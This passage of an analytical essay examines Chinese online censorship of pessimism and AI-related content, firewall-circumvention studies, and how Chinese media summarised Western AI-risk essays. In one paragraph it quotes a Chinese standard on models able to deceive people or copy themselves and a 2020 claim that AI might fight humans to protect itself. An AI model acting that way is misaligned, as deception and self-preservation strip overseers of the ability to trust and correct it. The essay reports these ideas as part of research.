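The CAC campaign most relevant to AI warnings doesn't mention them. On 22 September 2025, the regulator began two months of action against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions" on social media, short-video and livestreaming platforms. Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* gives a detailed account of the notice, which has four categories:

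- **Group antagonism:** using people's identity, region or gender to stir up conflict, or encouraging fans to attack and report others.
- **Fear and anxiety:** inventing disasters, spreading economic rumours as "insider information", promoting conspiracy theories, or posing as an expert to sell courses by making people anxious about jobs, relationships or education.
- **Violence and hostility:** sharing gory footage or using AI to glamorize violence.
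- **Excessive pessimism:** claiming that "hard work is useless" or "education is useless", exaggerating isolated bad cases, or creating gloomy memes for others to copy.

AI appears in this account only as a tool for making violent content, but some worries about AI and jobs come close to the notice's wording. The table compares five invented posts with the notice. The phrase about "world-weariness" comes from the notice as quoted in Dawn's *China says combating 'malicious' content in 2-month social media crackdown* (2025).

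| Invented post | Closest wording | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| "Why finish my accounting degree? Software will have the job before I do." | "Education is useless" | Yes |
| "AI will take your job by 2028. My 999-yuan course will save you." | Posing as an expert to sell courses through anxiety | Yes, if the expertise is fake |
| "My cousin at the ministry says 30 million office jobs will go next year." | Economic rumours as "insider information" | Yes, if it is invented |
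| "On Monday my company replaced our team of six with software." | Exaggerating isolated bad cases | Only if a moderator thinks it exaggerates |
| "Once a machine can outthink all of us, we may not be able to switch it off." | "Negative outlooks on life such as world-weariness" | Only on a very broad reading |

Platforms are unlikely to make such fine distinctions. The Jamestown Foundation found that platforms responded to the vague criteria by indiscriminately deleting posts or reducing their reach. The China Media Project, a research group, argues that such campaigns are deliberately vague to instil fear.

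Most of the people who lost their accounts were famous. The best-known was Zhang Xuefeng, an education adviser with 65 million followers who often talked about how hard it was for graduates to find work. The Jamestown Foundation reports that all of Zhang's accounts were blocked on the first day of the campaign and restored a month later. In the first livestream after that, Zhang said every university subject had great potential and that graduates in any field could find a satisfying job.

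Zhang is the closest precedent for an influencer who tells students that AI will make their degrees worthless, but the case is hard to interpret because the authorities gave no reason. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* reports that Zhang also sold parents a university admissions package for 17,999 yuan (about $2,500), which could count as profiting from anxiety. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) mentions a leaked video in which Zhang promised a large donation towards an invasion of Taiwan. It also describes a milder penalty, a temporary block on gaining new followers.

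Three other influencers lost their accounts within a week, according to Global Voices. Hu Chenfeng made videos about the cost of living and divided consumers into "Apple people" and poorer "Android people". Lan Zhanfei made videos about travelling abroad and living a carefree single life. The third, known as Fangzhang, had bullied other bloggers online, a more conventional offence.

Weeks before the campaign, when youth unemployment was 18.9 percent, platforms also banned several video bloggers who practised "lying flat", or opting out of the competition for jobs and status. One of them, Xiao A, slept in internet cafés and cheap hostels, ate one takeaway meal a day, and often seemed cheerful about it.

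The regulator targeted pessimism both before and after this campaign. It first named pessimism as a target in December 2023, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China's online censors target short videos, artificial intelligence and 'pessimism'*. In February 2026 it included negative sentiments again in a campaign for the Spring Festival holiday, which Jiang (2026) describes in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*.

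### Good news about AI and jobs

While platforms removed gloomy posts about work, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, printed cheerful articles about it. Farquharson describes a "boosterish" series in 2026 on stabilizing employment. It presented several kinds of AI work as exciting new opportunities: labelling data for AI models, training industrial robots, generating videos, and "vibe-coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI). Other articles in the newspaper called for lifelong learning and emphasized retraining people more than protecting their existing jobs.

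A run of good news isn't necessarily flooding. Farquharson reports none of the methods Roberts describes, such as identical stories printed on instruction or posts under false names, and no sudden increase in good news just after bad news. The series appeared openly in a party newspaper and matches a policy the government is pursuing anyway. The state wants people to retrain as data annotators and AI trainers, and it subsidizes AI video production.

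Nor did the good news crowd out the bad, even in official publications:

- In November 2025, while the campaign against pessimism was still running, the Central Party School's newspaper, *Study Times*, printed an article on how to respond to AI's impact on employment. Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document* places it among the arguments that severe job losses are unavoidable. Its author worked at a think tank under the national planning agency.
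- In April 2026 the news site *The Paper* published a law scholar's argument that China needs legislation to prevent mass unemployment from AI, according to Trivium China's *Policy discourse signals growing worry about AI and jobs* (2026).
- In June 2026 the trade union newspaper urged regulators to supervise workplace algorithms more closely and give unions a greater say. Energy Connects' *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* calls this "unusually blunt" for a state-run paper.

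Ordinary users disagreed with the cheerful stories too. Farquharson found people on social media who described AI training jobs as repetitive and badly paid, with certificates that employers don't value. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* reports that when a layoff case involving AI drew attention on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, many users argued that the company was using AI as an excuse to avoid severance pay. Some complained that Chinese labour law doesn't punish employers enough, which is mild criticism of the state.

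On this evidence, the series is ordinary promotion, though it could be part of a larger effort that nobody has leaked. The surviving comments also don't show how many people saw them. If flooding after a protest over AI layoffs followed the pattern in the Zhanggong e-mails, it might not mention AI, so researchers who searched only for cheerful articles about AI jobs would miss it.

### Why censor a mood?

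The campaign against pessimism is hard to reconcile with collective action theory. People who "lie flat" withdraw from public life, which is almost the opposite of collective action. King and colleagues argued in 2017 that the government has little reason to censor grievances, because everyone already knows they are widespread. Yet in 2025 the regulator told platforms to remove posts that dwell on them.

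State critique theory doesn't explain the campaign well either, because many of the targets never mentioned the government. Index on Censorship suggests that moaning is close to blaming the authorities in a country where the state claims responsibility for everything. It also suggests a more practical motive, that the government needs young people to keep striving and worries that they will give up. If so, censors remove gloomy posts to protect the economy and the birth rate, whether or not the posts could lead to a protest.

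Collective action theory can't be defended by arguing that despair makes people readier to protest later, because the theory defines collective action potential narrowly.

A better defense of the main 2013 finding is that an official notice doesn't show what share of posts censors deleted. Censors may have removed a few famous pessimists and a small share of gloomy posts while still removing most posts about real protests. In that case, the finding would still hold, but the authorities would have added pessimism as a second target.

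Xi Jinping has expressed both concerns. In a speech to the Politburo in November 2025, which a party journal published a year later, he told officials to stop inflammatory behaviour online from "spilling over into offline settings", which is close to what the authorities fear according to collective action theory. He also said that unhealthy content "pollutes social morals" and that platforms should spread "positive energy", according to the translation in China Digital Times' *Netizen Voices* (2026). Xi seems to see AI more as a help in controlling the internet than as a threat to that control, according to a note by CSET's translators on Xinhua's official summary of the speech, *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*.

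This makes expressing despair about AI taking jobs riskier than the 2013 findings imply, at least during a campaign and for people with large audiences. The risk may depend more on the lesson an author draws from a forecast than on the forecast itself. An economist who predicts severe job losses and proposes retraining can publish in a party newspaper, while a popular video blogger who makes the same prediction and tells viewers to stop studying could lose their account.

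## What sudden blocks and crises show about the firewall

Chinese censors can delete a post on a Chinese platform, but they can only make an essay about AI risk on a foreign website harder to reach. Researchers can't measure the effect of this barrier just by comparing people who get past the Great Firewall with people who don't, because those who do are already richer, better educated and more interested in politics.

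One solution is a natural experiment. Researchers use an outside event that suddenly changes what people can read or want to read, rather than assigning people to groups as Chen and Yang did with their students. They compare behaviour just before and just after the event. Because something else may have changed at the same time, they also look for similar people whom the event did not affect.

Suppose a foreign news account normally gains 100 followers a day from mainland China and 100 from Hong Kong, which is outside the firewall. After a shock, it gains 150 a day from the mainland, or 1.5 times the normal number, and 120 from Hong Kong, or 1.2 times. The researchers divide 1.5 by 1.2 to get 1.25, and so estimate that the effect specific to the mainland is a 25 percent increase.

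### The block on Instagram

On 26 September 2014, protesters in Hong Kong began sit-ins over the city's electoral system. Three days later China blocked Instagram, reportedly because officials feared that pictures of police using tear gas would reach the mainland. Instagram was popular there, and most people used it for entertainment.

Hobbs and Roberts (2018) collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. After China blocked Instagram, anyone who posted from the mainland must have got past the firewall. The sample averaged 6,368 users a day before the block and 3,376 afterwards, so about 53 percent kept posting. Before the block, these users had received more likes and comments than those who stopped, which suggests that they continued out of habit rather than protest.

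Many of them seem to have been new to getting past the firewall. The number of VPNs among China's ten most downloaded iPhone productivity apps rose from zero on 28 September to four the next day.

A person who gets past the firewall to use Instagram can also open other blocked sites. Hobbs and Roberts call this the gateway effect. On the day of the block, the number of people in mainland China opening accounts on Twitter, blocked there since 2009, jumped by more than 600 percent. Almost 80 percent of the accounts these newcomers first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. Yet by their second day, the newcomers were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Readers also opened politically sensitive Chinese Wikipedia pages that the firewall blocked, including a list of the websites China blocks and pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

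The timing suggests that the block, rather than the protests themselves, caused all this. Twitter use in the mainland barely changed during the first days of the protests and jumped only when the block began. It did not jump in Hong Kong, which had the protests but not the block.

Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people got past the firewall to keep using Instagram. The higher figure is very rough because it assumes that 5 percent of China's internet users had been on Instagram, a share taken from surveys about Facebook.

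They also checked whether the effect lasted. The block had led about six times as many people as usual to join Twitter. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, people who had joined in the week after the block were about half as likely to discuss his death there as people who had joined in a normal week of 2014. But so many had joined that they still outnumbered a normal week's newcomers in the discussion by about three to one. The block had a political effect mainly because it disrupted so many people's habits.

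Material that China had blocked for years gained readers after the ban, but Instagram itself did not become more popular. Nearly half of its users in China stopped posting, and Hobbs and Roberts found no sign that the ban attracted new ones.

They expect a gateway effect mainly under these conditions:

- The block is sudden enough to interrupt a habit.
- People can't easily switch to something similar.
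- People are unlikely to be punished for getting past the firewall.

### The first COVID-19 lockdown

*COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) examines a change in demand, unlike the Instagram study, which concerns a change in access. The government locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, after official news sources had been slow to acknowledge the epidemic. By mid-February about 780 million people were under some kind of travel restriction.

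The number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from the mainland rose 1.4-fold right after the lockdown began, and was still about 10 percent higher after it ended. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, Twitter activity doubled and was still at that level 30 days later. By an earlier estimate, Twitter had 3.2 million users in China, so a 10 percent rise would mean about 320,000 new ones, which is far fewer than one in a thousand of China's internet users.

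Chang and colleagues used Hong Kong as their comparison, as in the invented example above. Foreign news agencies, independent Chinese journalists and activists gained followers faster from the mainland than from Hong Kong, but entertainers did not. The researchers estimate that about 52,000 additional accounts followed foreign news agencies because of the crisis, and that nearly 90 percent of the mainland followers remained a year later.

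People also read about subjects that had nothing to do with the epidemic. The table shows how views of Wikipedia changed during lockdowns, compared with December 2019. The last three columns are relative to the rest of that language's Wikipedia, so 1.00 means that views of a group of pages grew at the same rate as views of everything else.

| Language | All pages | Current leaders | Past leaders | Pages the country blocks or used to block |
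|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.09 | 1.86 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Persian | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Russian | 1.23 | 1.73 | 0.90 | – |
| German | 1.16 | 2.36 | 1.21 | – |
| Italian | 1.47 | 3.29 | 1.17 | – |

Views of the sensitive Chinese pages rose by about 25 percent (1.09 × 1.15). In most of these languages, people read more about the politicians in charge, as expected in an emergency. Chinese was the only language in which they also read consistently more about past leaders. The German and Italian figures for past leaders come from short spikes that did not coincide with the lockdowns. Iran had once blocked some Wikipedia pages but no longer did, and Persian readers showed no special interest in those pages. Chang and colleagues conclude that the surge in China came from the censorship itself, because people who had just got past the firewall found years of hidden material.

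The Wikipedia figures identify readers by language, not country, so they include Chinese speakers abroad. Boredom probably also contributed to the rise in Twitter use, which was at first largest in provinces where people had stopped moving around. But Twitter use stayed high after the link with reduced movement had disappeared.

The reading also didn't necessarily turn anyone against the government. Surveys found that support for the Communist Party rose during the pandemic, possibly because people approved of how it handled the disease. Foreign news was also full of criticism of the United States, which may have made China look better by comparison.

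### Which AI warnings the firewall blocks

Both studies are about sites that China blocks, but the best-known foreign AI warnings don't seem to be blocked. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. Its website could be reached from mainland China without a VPN that month, even though the story includes a democratic revolution in China. A year later, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) found that *AI 2027* and three other prominent Western essays all appeared to be freely accessible there. One of them, by the head of Anthropic, describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

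Recent evidence is limited. GreatFire publishes tests of whether many web addresses open in mainland China. In February 2026, the OpenAI help page that lists the countries where ChatGPT is available opened there. A brief web search found no similar record for the *AI 2027* site, or for LessWrong and other forums that discuss AI risk. Independent testing has also become harder. OONI, a project that measures internet censorship around the world, reports that China began blocking its website and testing app in July 2023.

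A site may also open in one province and not in another. Researchers found that Henan province was running its own firewall, which had blocked 4.2 million domains over time, more than five times as many as the national firewall.

The authorities have been much stricter with foreign AI services than with foreign AI warnings. Besides ChatGPT, they have blocked Hugging Face, an American site where developers share AI models. The difference makes sense if officials worry mainly about what a service might produce. Unlike an essay on losing control of AI, whose content is fixed, a foreign chatbot will write about Tiananmen for anyone who asks.

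### Language and length

An essay can be tedious to read even if censors do nothing to it. *AI 2027* is 71 pages long and in English. Researchers who searched Chinese platforms soon after its release found only one full Chinese translation, which had 105 views and had apparently been produced by the AI model Gemini.

By contrast, a thread about the scenario on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had about 155,000 views, or roughly 1,500 for every view of the translation. Duff estimates that Chinese articles and posts about *AI 2027* drew more than a million readers in total. So many people were interested in the subject, but few wanted to read the whole scenario. Most read a summary instead, which often left out what the original says about China.

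The count of 105 views probably makes the language barrier look larger than it was. Researchers recorded it within weeks of publication, and some people on Zhihu had evidently read the English version. Others could have used translation software. But Roberts's argument about friction applies here too. If a summary takes five minutes to read and the original takes an afternoon, mildly curious readers will choose the summary, whether or not anyone intended that.

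A well-known Chinese speaker might reach more people than a translated essay. In 2026 the journalist Chai Jing, who made *Under the Dome*, released a YouTube video about the Tiananmen crackdown. HRIC reports that it got nearly half a million views in three days and that many young Chinese discussed it online. The count doesn't show how many viewers were in mainland China.

### If China suddenly blocked AI material

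The Instagram study suggests that an abrupt ban on familiar AI material could backfire, but the result would depend on what the authorities banned.

Suppose 5,000 people in mainland China regularly read a foreign forum about AI risk, and the government blocks it overnight. If they behaved like Instagram's users, about 2,350 of them, nearly half, would stop reading it. Those who continued would already know the forum's arguments.

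Suppose China blocked a foreign programming site with 2 million regular users in the mainland. About 1.06 million would keep using it. If half of them had never got past the firewall before, and one in a hundred of these newcomers then came across a blocked essay on AI risk, the essay would gain about 5,300 readers. Blocking a popular AI tool could therefore spread AI warnings more than blocking the warnings would.

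Banning the warnings might make people curious about them, although Instagram's users did not react this way when it was blocked. Substitutes would limit the disruption to readers' habits, since someone who could no longer open the *AI 2027* site would still find dozens of Chinese summaries.

The block on Hugging Face is the closest real case. L-Squared reports in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* that the site had been unreachable since at least 12 September 2023. A Beijing engineer posted almost daily updates on Zhihu about trying to get it restored, including by phoning one government office after another. The engineer's answer received 1,000 upvotes before it was blocked too. Other users complained that the Chinese alternatives weren't good enough and that the country would fall behind in AI.

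The sudden block of Hugging Face drew attention, at least among developers, and much of it was hostile. But no study seems to have measured whether more people got past the firewall as a result, or what else they read. Many of the researchers who needed the site already had legal access to a VPN through their employers, which would have weakened any gateway effect. The reason for the block was also unclear, according to Semafor's *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*. And Hugging Face is a tool, so the case can't show how people would react to losing a warning.

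The authorities may never provide a better test, because they could slow an AI forum down gradually, as they did with Google, instead of blocking it overnight.

### If an AI incident frightened people

The COVID-19 study suggests that a frightening AI incident would lead more people in China to seek out foreign news. Some of them would then read about subjects unrelated to AI. Likewise, people looking for foreign news during an earthquake or a banking crisis might come across essays on superintelligence.

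The size of the effect would probably depend on where the incident happened and how Chinese media covered it. In January 2020 people feared for their lives, official news was slow, and many were stuck at home for weeks. An AI system that cut off the electricity in several Chinese cities might create similar conditions, especially if officials said little about the cause. An accident in California would not, because Chinese media could report it freely and most people would feel no need to look further.

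Nobody has tested this prediction, because no AI incident has yet disrupted daily life in China as the epidemic did. When one does, the response will be harder to measure. Both studies relied on large amounts of data that Twitter, now called X, no longer gives researchers for free.

### Greater risks for readers

Both predictions also assume that people can get past the firewall without much danger. Hobbs and Roberts wrote in 2018 that China did not punish people who did so, but that is no longer a safe assumption. L-Squared mentions a programmer who lost three years' salary for using a VPN. According to China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (2026), universities, hospitals and government departments in many parts of China have tightened their controls since September 2026. Their measures range from issuing legal warnings to buying equipment that identifies users by name. China Digital Times'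 *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) examines tender documents for such systems and concludes that the authorities are gradually shifting from blocking people to investigating and catching them.

Few people may be getting past the firewall in any case. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) used leaked traffic records from Xinjiang to study VPN use. According to HRIC's summary, only about 4 percent of the region's internet traffic went abroad, and the share of people using VPNs seemed to be a few percent, not the 30 percent that many sources give for China. Xinjiang is China's most heavily policed region, so the national share could well be higher.

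For now, these risks matter less for AI warnings than for most foreign political writing, because a student in Wuhan can apparently open *AI 2027* without a VPN. If China blocked the site, the student would have to break the rules to read it. Fear would then deter some readers who would put up with a slow connection or a long English text.

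## Studies of how Chinese media and users discuss Western AI warnings

Most people in China who hear about foreign AI warnings read only a Chinese summary, so the people who write the summaries decide how much of a warning reaches them. Researchers have studied early Chinese reactions to *AI 2027*, Chinese articles about four Western essays, and Weibo posts about generative AI. Their work is the most direct evidence of what happens to AI warnings online in China, although none of the researchers tracked deletions.

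### The first days of *AI 2027*

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, researchers searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs for reactions, mostly from 4 to 7 April. They described nine items in detail: an article that ran on two mainstream sites, a thread on Zhihu, two videos and five blog posts. The sample is too small for meaningful percentages, but the researchers could compare each item with *AI 2027* to see what its author had left out.

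The most prominent article came from AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers. Sina Finance and the news site *The Paper* also ran it. Its headline announced a "doomsday timeline" in which superintelligence takes over the world in 2027, and the timeline's last entry gave humans only a few months to keep control of their future. The timeline left out everything about China, including the mid-2026 entry, in which China wakes up to the race for advanced AI. Readers of these sites could learn that humanity might lose control of AI, but not that a race between China and the United States helps cause this in the original scenario.

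Other writers cut less. A presenter on the video site Bilibili kept most of the early scenes involving China but skipped the protests against the Chinese government that occur in one of the two endings. The blogger Liu Wei described Chinese spies stealing an American AI model and a Chinese AI betraying its makers, and referred to China as "East Big". Liu's blog ran on WordPress, which is hard to use in mainland China, so Liu may have been writing from abroad.

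On Juejin, a site for programmers, one author called *AI 2027* "a science fiction article" and then covered the race, the stolen model and even Taiwan. The researchers think the label allowed the author to discuss these subjects without being censored. But the post had only 24 views after two weeks, so moderators may not have noticed it.

The Zhihu thread was frank and popular. Users debated how hard it would be to make AI follow human intentions, whether companies should keep their models secret, and what American chip restrictions would do to China. Many complained that the scenario was biased against China, and some wanted their government to take a harder line with the United States. So people could discuss the race in front of a large audience, but many raised it to defend China. Both state critique theory and collective action theory predict that such comments will survive. The thread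 doesn't show what would have happened to a user who agreed with the scenario's portrait of the Chinese government.

One excerpt is hard for every theory to explain. Someone posted 46 minutes, with Chinese subtitles, of a three-hour podcast interview with two of the scenario's authors. The excerpt lacked the section on the race with China, as one might expect, but it also lacked the section on misalignment, the problem of AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Misalignment is about as abstract as an AI warning can be, and it doesn't blame any government or lead people to protest.

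The researchers suspected that the uploader wanted to avoid questions of control and global power, but the uploader may simply have stopped after 46 minutes. The excerpt consists of the first four sections of the interview, in order, and it also lacks a harmless section on whether superintelligence could transform science.

Some authors may also have left out China without deciding to, because they were summarizing a summary that had already omitted it. AI Era's headline gave the length of *AI 2027* as 76 pages instead of 71, and several other Chinese items contained the same mistake, so their authors had probably copied from one another. One blog with the error didn't mention China either. One editor's caution can therefore lead to the same omission in many writers' work.

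### The paragraph about the Communist Party

Duff collected a larger sample of 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays, all of which predict superintelligence within a few years. *AI 2027* attracted 20 or more Chinese articles, as did *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic. *Situational Awareness*, which calls for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, attracted 13, some of them a year late, after its author's hedge fund had done well. *Superintelligence Strategy*, about how states might deter each other from building superintelligence, attracted only six.

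Of the 61 sources, 85 percent reported the essays neutrally. Some writers were openly sympathetic. AI Era described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", although he campaigns for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although Duff considers it a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 percent for *AI 2027* (roughly 12 articles) and 18 percent for Amodei's essay (roughly four). The race drives the plot of *AI 2027*, so the scenario is probably harder to summarize without mentioning it.

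Amodei's essay also describes the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat, and Chinese writers handled this in different ways. One technology account wrote about "misuse for seizing power" in general terms. A headhunting firm published a translation that replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news service, translated nearly all of the essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party.

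The Wall Street News translation is the most informative single case in these studies. A short summary has to leave out most of an essay, so any one omission means little, but the editors of this translation had room for almost everything. They kept Amodei's general discussion of how authoritarian rulers could misuse AI and removed the paragraph that named the Party. Neither length nor a general dislike of gloomy forecasts can explain that choice.

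Duff thinks that individual writers and editors made most of the cuts without instructions from the state, because the original essays are freely accessible and some Chinese sources discuss the essays' claims about China. An editor would hardly need instructions, since the CAC's 2020 provisions already ban content "harming the honor or interests of the State", and a foreign executive's claim that the ruling party endangers the world could easily fall under that ban.

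### Worried posts on Weibo

Articles about Western essays come mostly from people who follow AI closely. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader public. The researchers used 18 search terms to collect 595,403 Weibo posts from January 2023 to the start of September 2024. Software trained on 2,200 hand-labelled posts then picked out those about AI's effects on society, and a DeepSeek model sorted these by topic and tone. This left 152,485 posts. In a check of 200 posts, the model's tone labels matched those of human coders 80 percent of the time.

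One of the study's 12 topics was long-term and existential risk, the closest of them to abstract warnings about superintelligence. Of the posts that mentioned it, 62.2 percent were negative, compared with 63.8 percent for privacy and 83.0 percent for misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings).

Existential risk was probably a minor topic. It is not among the six topics that Lai and colleagues list as each appearing in more than 11 percent of the posts, so presumably no more than about 17,000 posts mentioned it. The most common topic was work and productivity, at 37 percent, and most of those posts were neutral.

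Thousands of pessimistic posts about AI were therefore visible on Weibo. This supports the prediction that abstract warnings survive, at least for the period up to autumn 2024. The data end a year before the regulator's campaign against pessimism, so they can't show whether the campaign changed anything.

The tone of the posts hardly changed over the 20 months. After adjusting for topic and search term, Lai and colleagues estimate that the negative share rose by 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. If censors had started removing negative posts about AI in 2024, that share should have fallen, unless users were becoming more negative at the same time.

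The data also include a volume burst about harm from AI, a surge of posts about deepfakes in late August 2024 that was large enough to distort the figures for the whole month. Collective action theory predicts that posts in such a burst will survive if nobody is gathering, and many evidently survived. But the researchers counted only the posts they could see, so the deletion rate during the burst is unknown.

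The theories disagree most about criticism of AI policy, and the study is less helpful on this subject. Most posts about governance and regulation were neutral. Critics may have kept quiet or had their posts deleted, but many people may also just have been sharing news of new rules.

Some Chinese discussion of AI was abstract even before ChatGPT. Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, analysed 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts from 2014 to 2020. About 45 percent of the articles and 65 percent of the posts discussed AI at a general or philosophical level. Most of the WeChat authors' examples of biased AI came from abroad, such as an Amazon recruiting program that favoured men. The only Chinese examples were companies that used algorithms to charge customers different prices.

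The method may have exaggerated this apparent caution. The researchers searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", phrases that philosophers use more than people complaining about a product do. They also mention that in 2018 Weibo users directly criticized the Chinese AI firm Megvii over a system for monitoring schoolchildren's faces and emotions. The education ministry later announced that it intended to regulate AI in schools. This fits Lorentzen's theory of tolerated criticism, in which the government uses complaints about companies to learn what needs attention.

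### How well the theories explain the cuts

The table compares what happened to five kinds of material with the predictions of the two main theories. The theories are about what censors remove, so the comparison assumes that writers and editors cut what they expect censors to object to.

| Material | Treatment in Chinese coverage | State critique theory | Collective action theory |
|---|---|---|---|
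| Forecasts that people will lose control of AI | Writers nearly always kept them | Survives | Survives |
| Competition between the US and China | Mentioned in 43 percent of Duff's sources, usually in passing | At risk if it makes China look bad | Survives |
| The Party as a threat to the world | Removed from a nearly complete translation | Removed | Survives |
| Fictional protests against the Chinese government | Skipped in a video that kept most early scenes about China | Removed | Survives, because the event isn't real |
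| The interview section on misalignment | Missing from the excerpt | Survives | Survives |

Both theories correctly predict that forecasts of losing control will survive, so this result doesn't help to choose between them, but the cuts do. Editors removed the passage about an American executive's disapproval of the Communist Party, even though it wouldn't have led anyone in China to gather. Even the fictional protests fall outside King and colleagues' definition.

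State critique theory explains these cuts better, and Shao's distinction explains them slightly better still, because calling the Party a threat to the world is plainly a political challenge, while Amodei's general remarks about authoritarian misuse name no one. But Shao's theory doesn't explain why more than half of Duff's sources avoided the subject of competition with the United States altogether, since Chinese officials talk about it openly.

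This is all compatible with the finding that censors in 2011 and 2013 deleted criticism and praise at similar rates. Writers may be more cautious than they need to be, like platforms that have to guess what to delete. The cuts therefore show what people in Chinese media believe is dangerous to publish. A warning that blames the Party may never reach a censor, even if the censor would have allowed it.

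There are other explanations for the pattern, and some of them fit part of the evidence.

The researchers who studied the first reactions to *AI 2027* thought that low readership might explain why the authorities left the subject alone. This was plausible in April 2025, when several of the posts had fewer than a thousand views, but it is less plausible now. By Duff's estimate, articles about Amodei's essay, like those about *AI 2027*, reached more than a million readers in total, and Zhihu threads about the essay had nearly 280,000 views. However, a million readers spread over 20 articles and many months are less conspicuous than they would be in one evening.

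**Reader interest.** Duff suggests that Chinese readers care more about new technology than about geopolitics. That would explain why short summaries focus on what AI will be able to do and why *Superintelligence Strategy* drew little interest. Readers may also dislike being cast as the villains, as some complained on Zhihu. But reader interest doesn't explain the cut to Amodei's essay, because an editor worried about boring readers would have removed more than one paragraph about the Party.

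Abstract warnings may survive censorship because officials issue similar ones. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2024 Chinese standard that tells AI companies to be careful with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also quotes Fang Binxing, the architect of the Great Firewall, who wrote in 2020 that AI systems might one day fight humans to protect themselves. China Media Project cites the researcher Matt Sheehan's argument that the term "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents has begun to include existential risks. Current statements can be vaguer. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to guide AI "with human wisdom and international consensus", which implies human control without naming the danger of losing it. If official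 endorsement is what protects these warnings, a change in the official line could make them risky, even if they still mobilized nobody.

State media have also repeated Western warnings about AI. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a September 2026 story from the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper under the *People's Daily*. The story reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Guangming Online, the website of another party newspaper, also carried it. The danger in the story came from an American company, so printing it carried little political risk. A story about three worried researchers at a Chinese company would better test whether state media are free to report such warnings.

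### Can outsiders read censorship as a signal?

The researchers who studied the first reactions to *AI 2027* had a further idea. Outsiders don't know how seriously China's leaders take superintelligence, so perhaps they could infer it from what the leaders censor. If the leadership came to see advanced AI as a critical matter of national security, the researchers would expect three changes:

- The authorities would block foreign forecasts of advanced AI more consistently, especially those about a race with China.
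- They would control discussion inside China more tightly, and acceptable accounts would become more alike.
- Officially approved messages about China's AI abilities and ambitions would appear.

A year later, Duff found little sign of the first two. The essays were still accessible, Chinese coverage ranged from full engagement to heavy cuts, and there seemed to be no coherent official account of where AI was heading. There is some official boasting, such as Chen and Gu's *Global Times* article celebrating the Chinese model Kimi K3 as the largest that anyone can download. But Chinese newspapers praise many national achievements, so this is weak evidence about superintelligence.

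The absence of censorship is weak evidence that China's leaders don't treat superintelligence as a security priority, while a new block would be stronger evidence that they do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Suppose also that the chance of the leaders blocking a site like *AI 2027* is 30 percent if superintelligence is a priority and 10 percent if it isn't. The observer should then lower the probability that superintelligence is a priority from 50 to 44 percent if the site stays open, or raise it to 75 percent if the site is blocked.

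A block might not be more likely even if superintelligence were a priority, because a government that wanted to build it would want its engineers to read what foreign engineers think. If a cautious editor removed the passages on China, their absence reflects only that editor's caution. Outsiders therefore can't infer the leadership's views from a cut without knowing who made it, and the researchers admit they usually can't tell.

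### Chinese reports of protests against AI abroad

The 2013 study of posts about a march in Hong Kong suggests, by analogy, that news of protests against foreign AI companies would survive censorship on the mainland. Such news does survive, at least when the protests are about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI.

In July 2026, Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, reported that Americans had protested against data centres in at least 125 places on a single day. The report named the coordinating group and listed its demands, including openness about new projects and ways to hold developers to their promises. In September, *2026 OpenAI 开发者日遭多个组织抗议* (杨, 2026) described a rally by more than 15 groups outside an OpenAI event in San Francisco. Protesters in cardboard robot costumes waved toy scythes near a banner saying that people matter more than AI. In November,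 *The Paper* released a video about what the data centre protesters want.

Some of this coverage takes the protesters' side. In *全美49个州爆发抗议*, an essay on the business site Huxiu, 格隆 (2026) counted 843 protest groups in 49 states, with about 700,000 participants, and asked why people at the bottom of society should bear the burden of technology companies' wish to change the world. In June, the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* printed a commentary that called the protesters' worries about electricity prices reasonable, in reply to American politicians who had accused China of stirring up the opposition.

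These articles also count against the prediction, based on Yang's research, that censors might object to detailed accounts of voters and legislators restraining AI companies abroad. The Cailian Press article explaining how New York's governor had halted large new data centres for a year stayed online. So did the Huxiu essay, which reported that voters in ten states would decide on 41 proposals about data centres.

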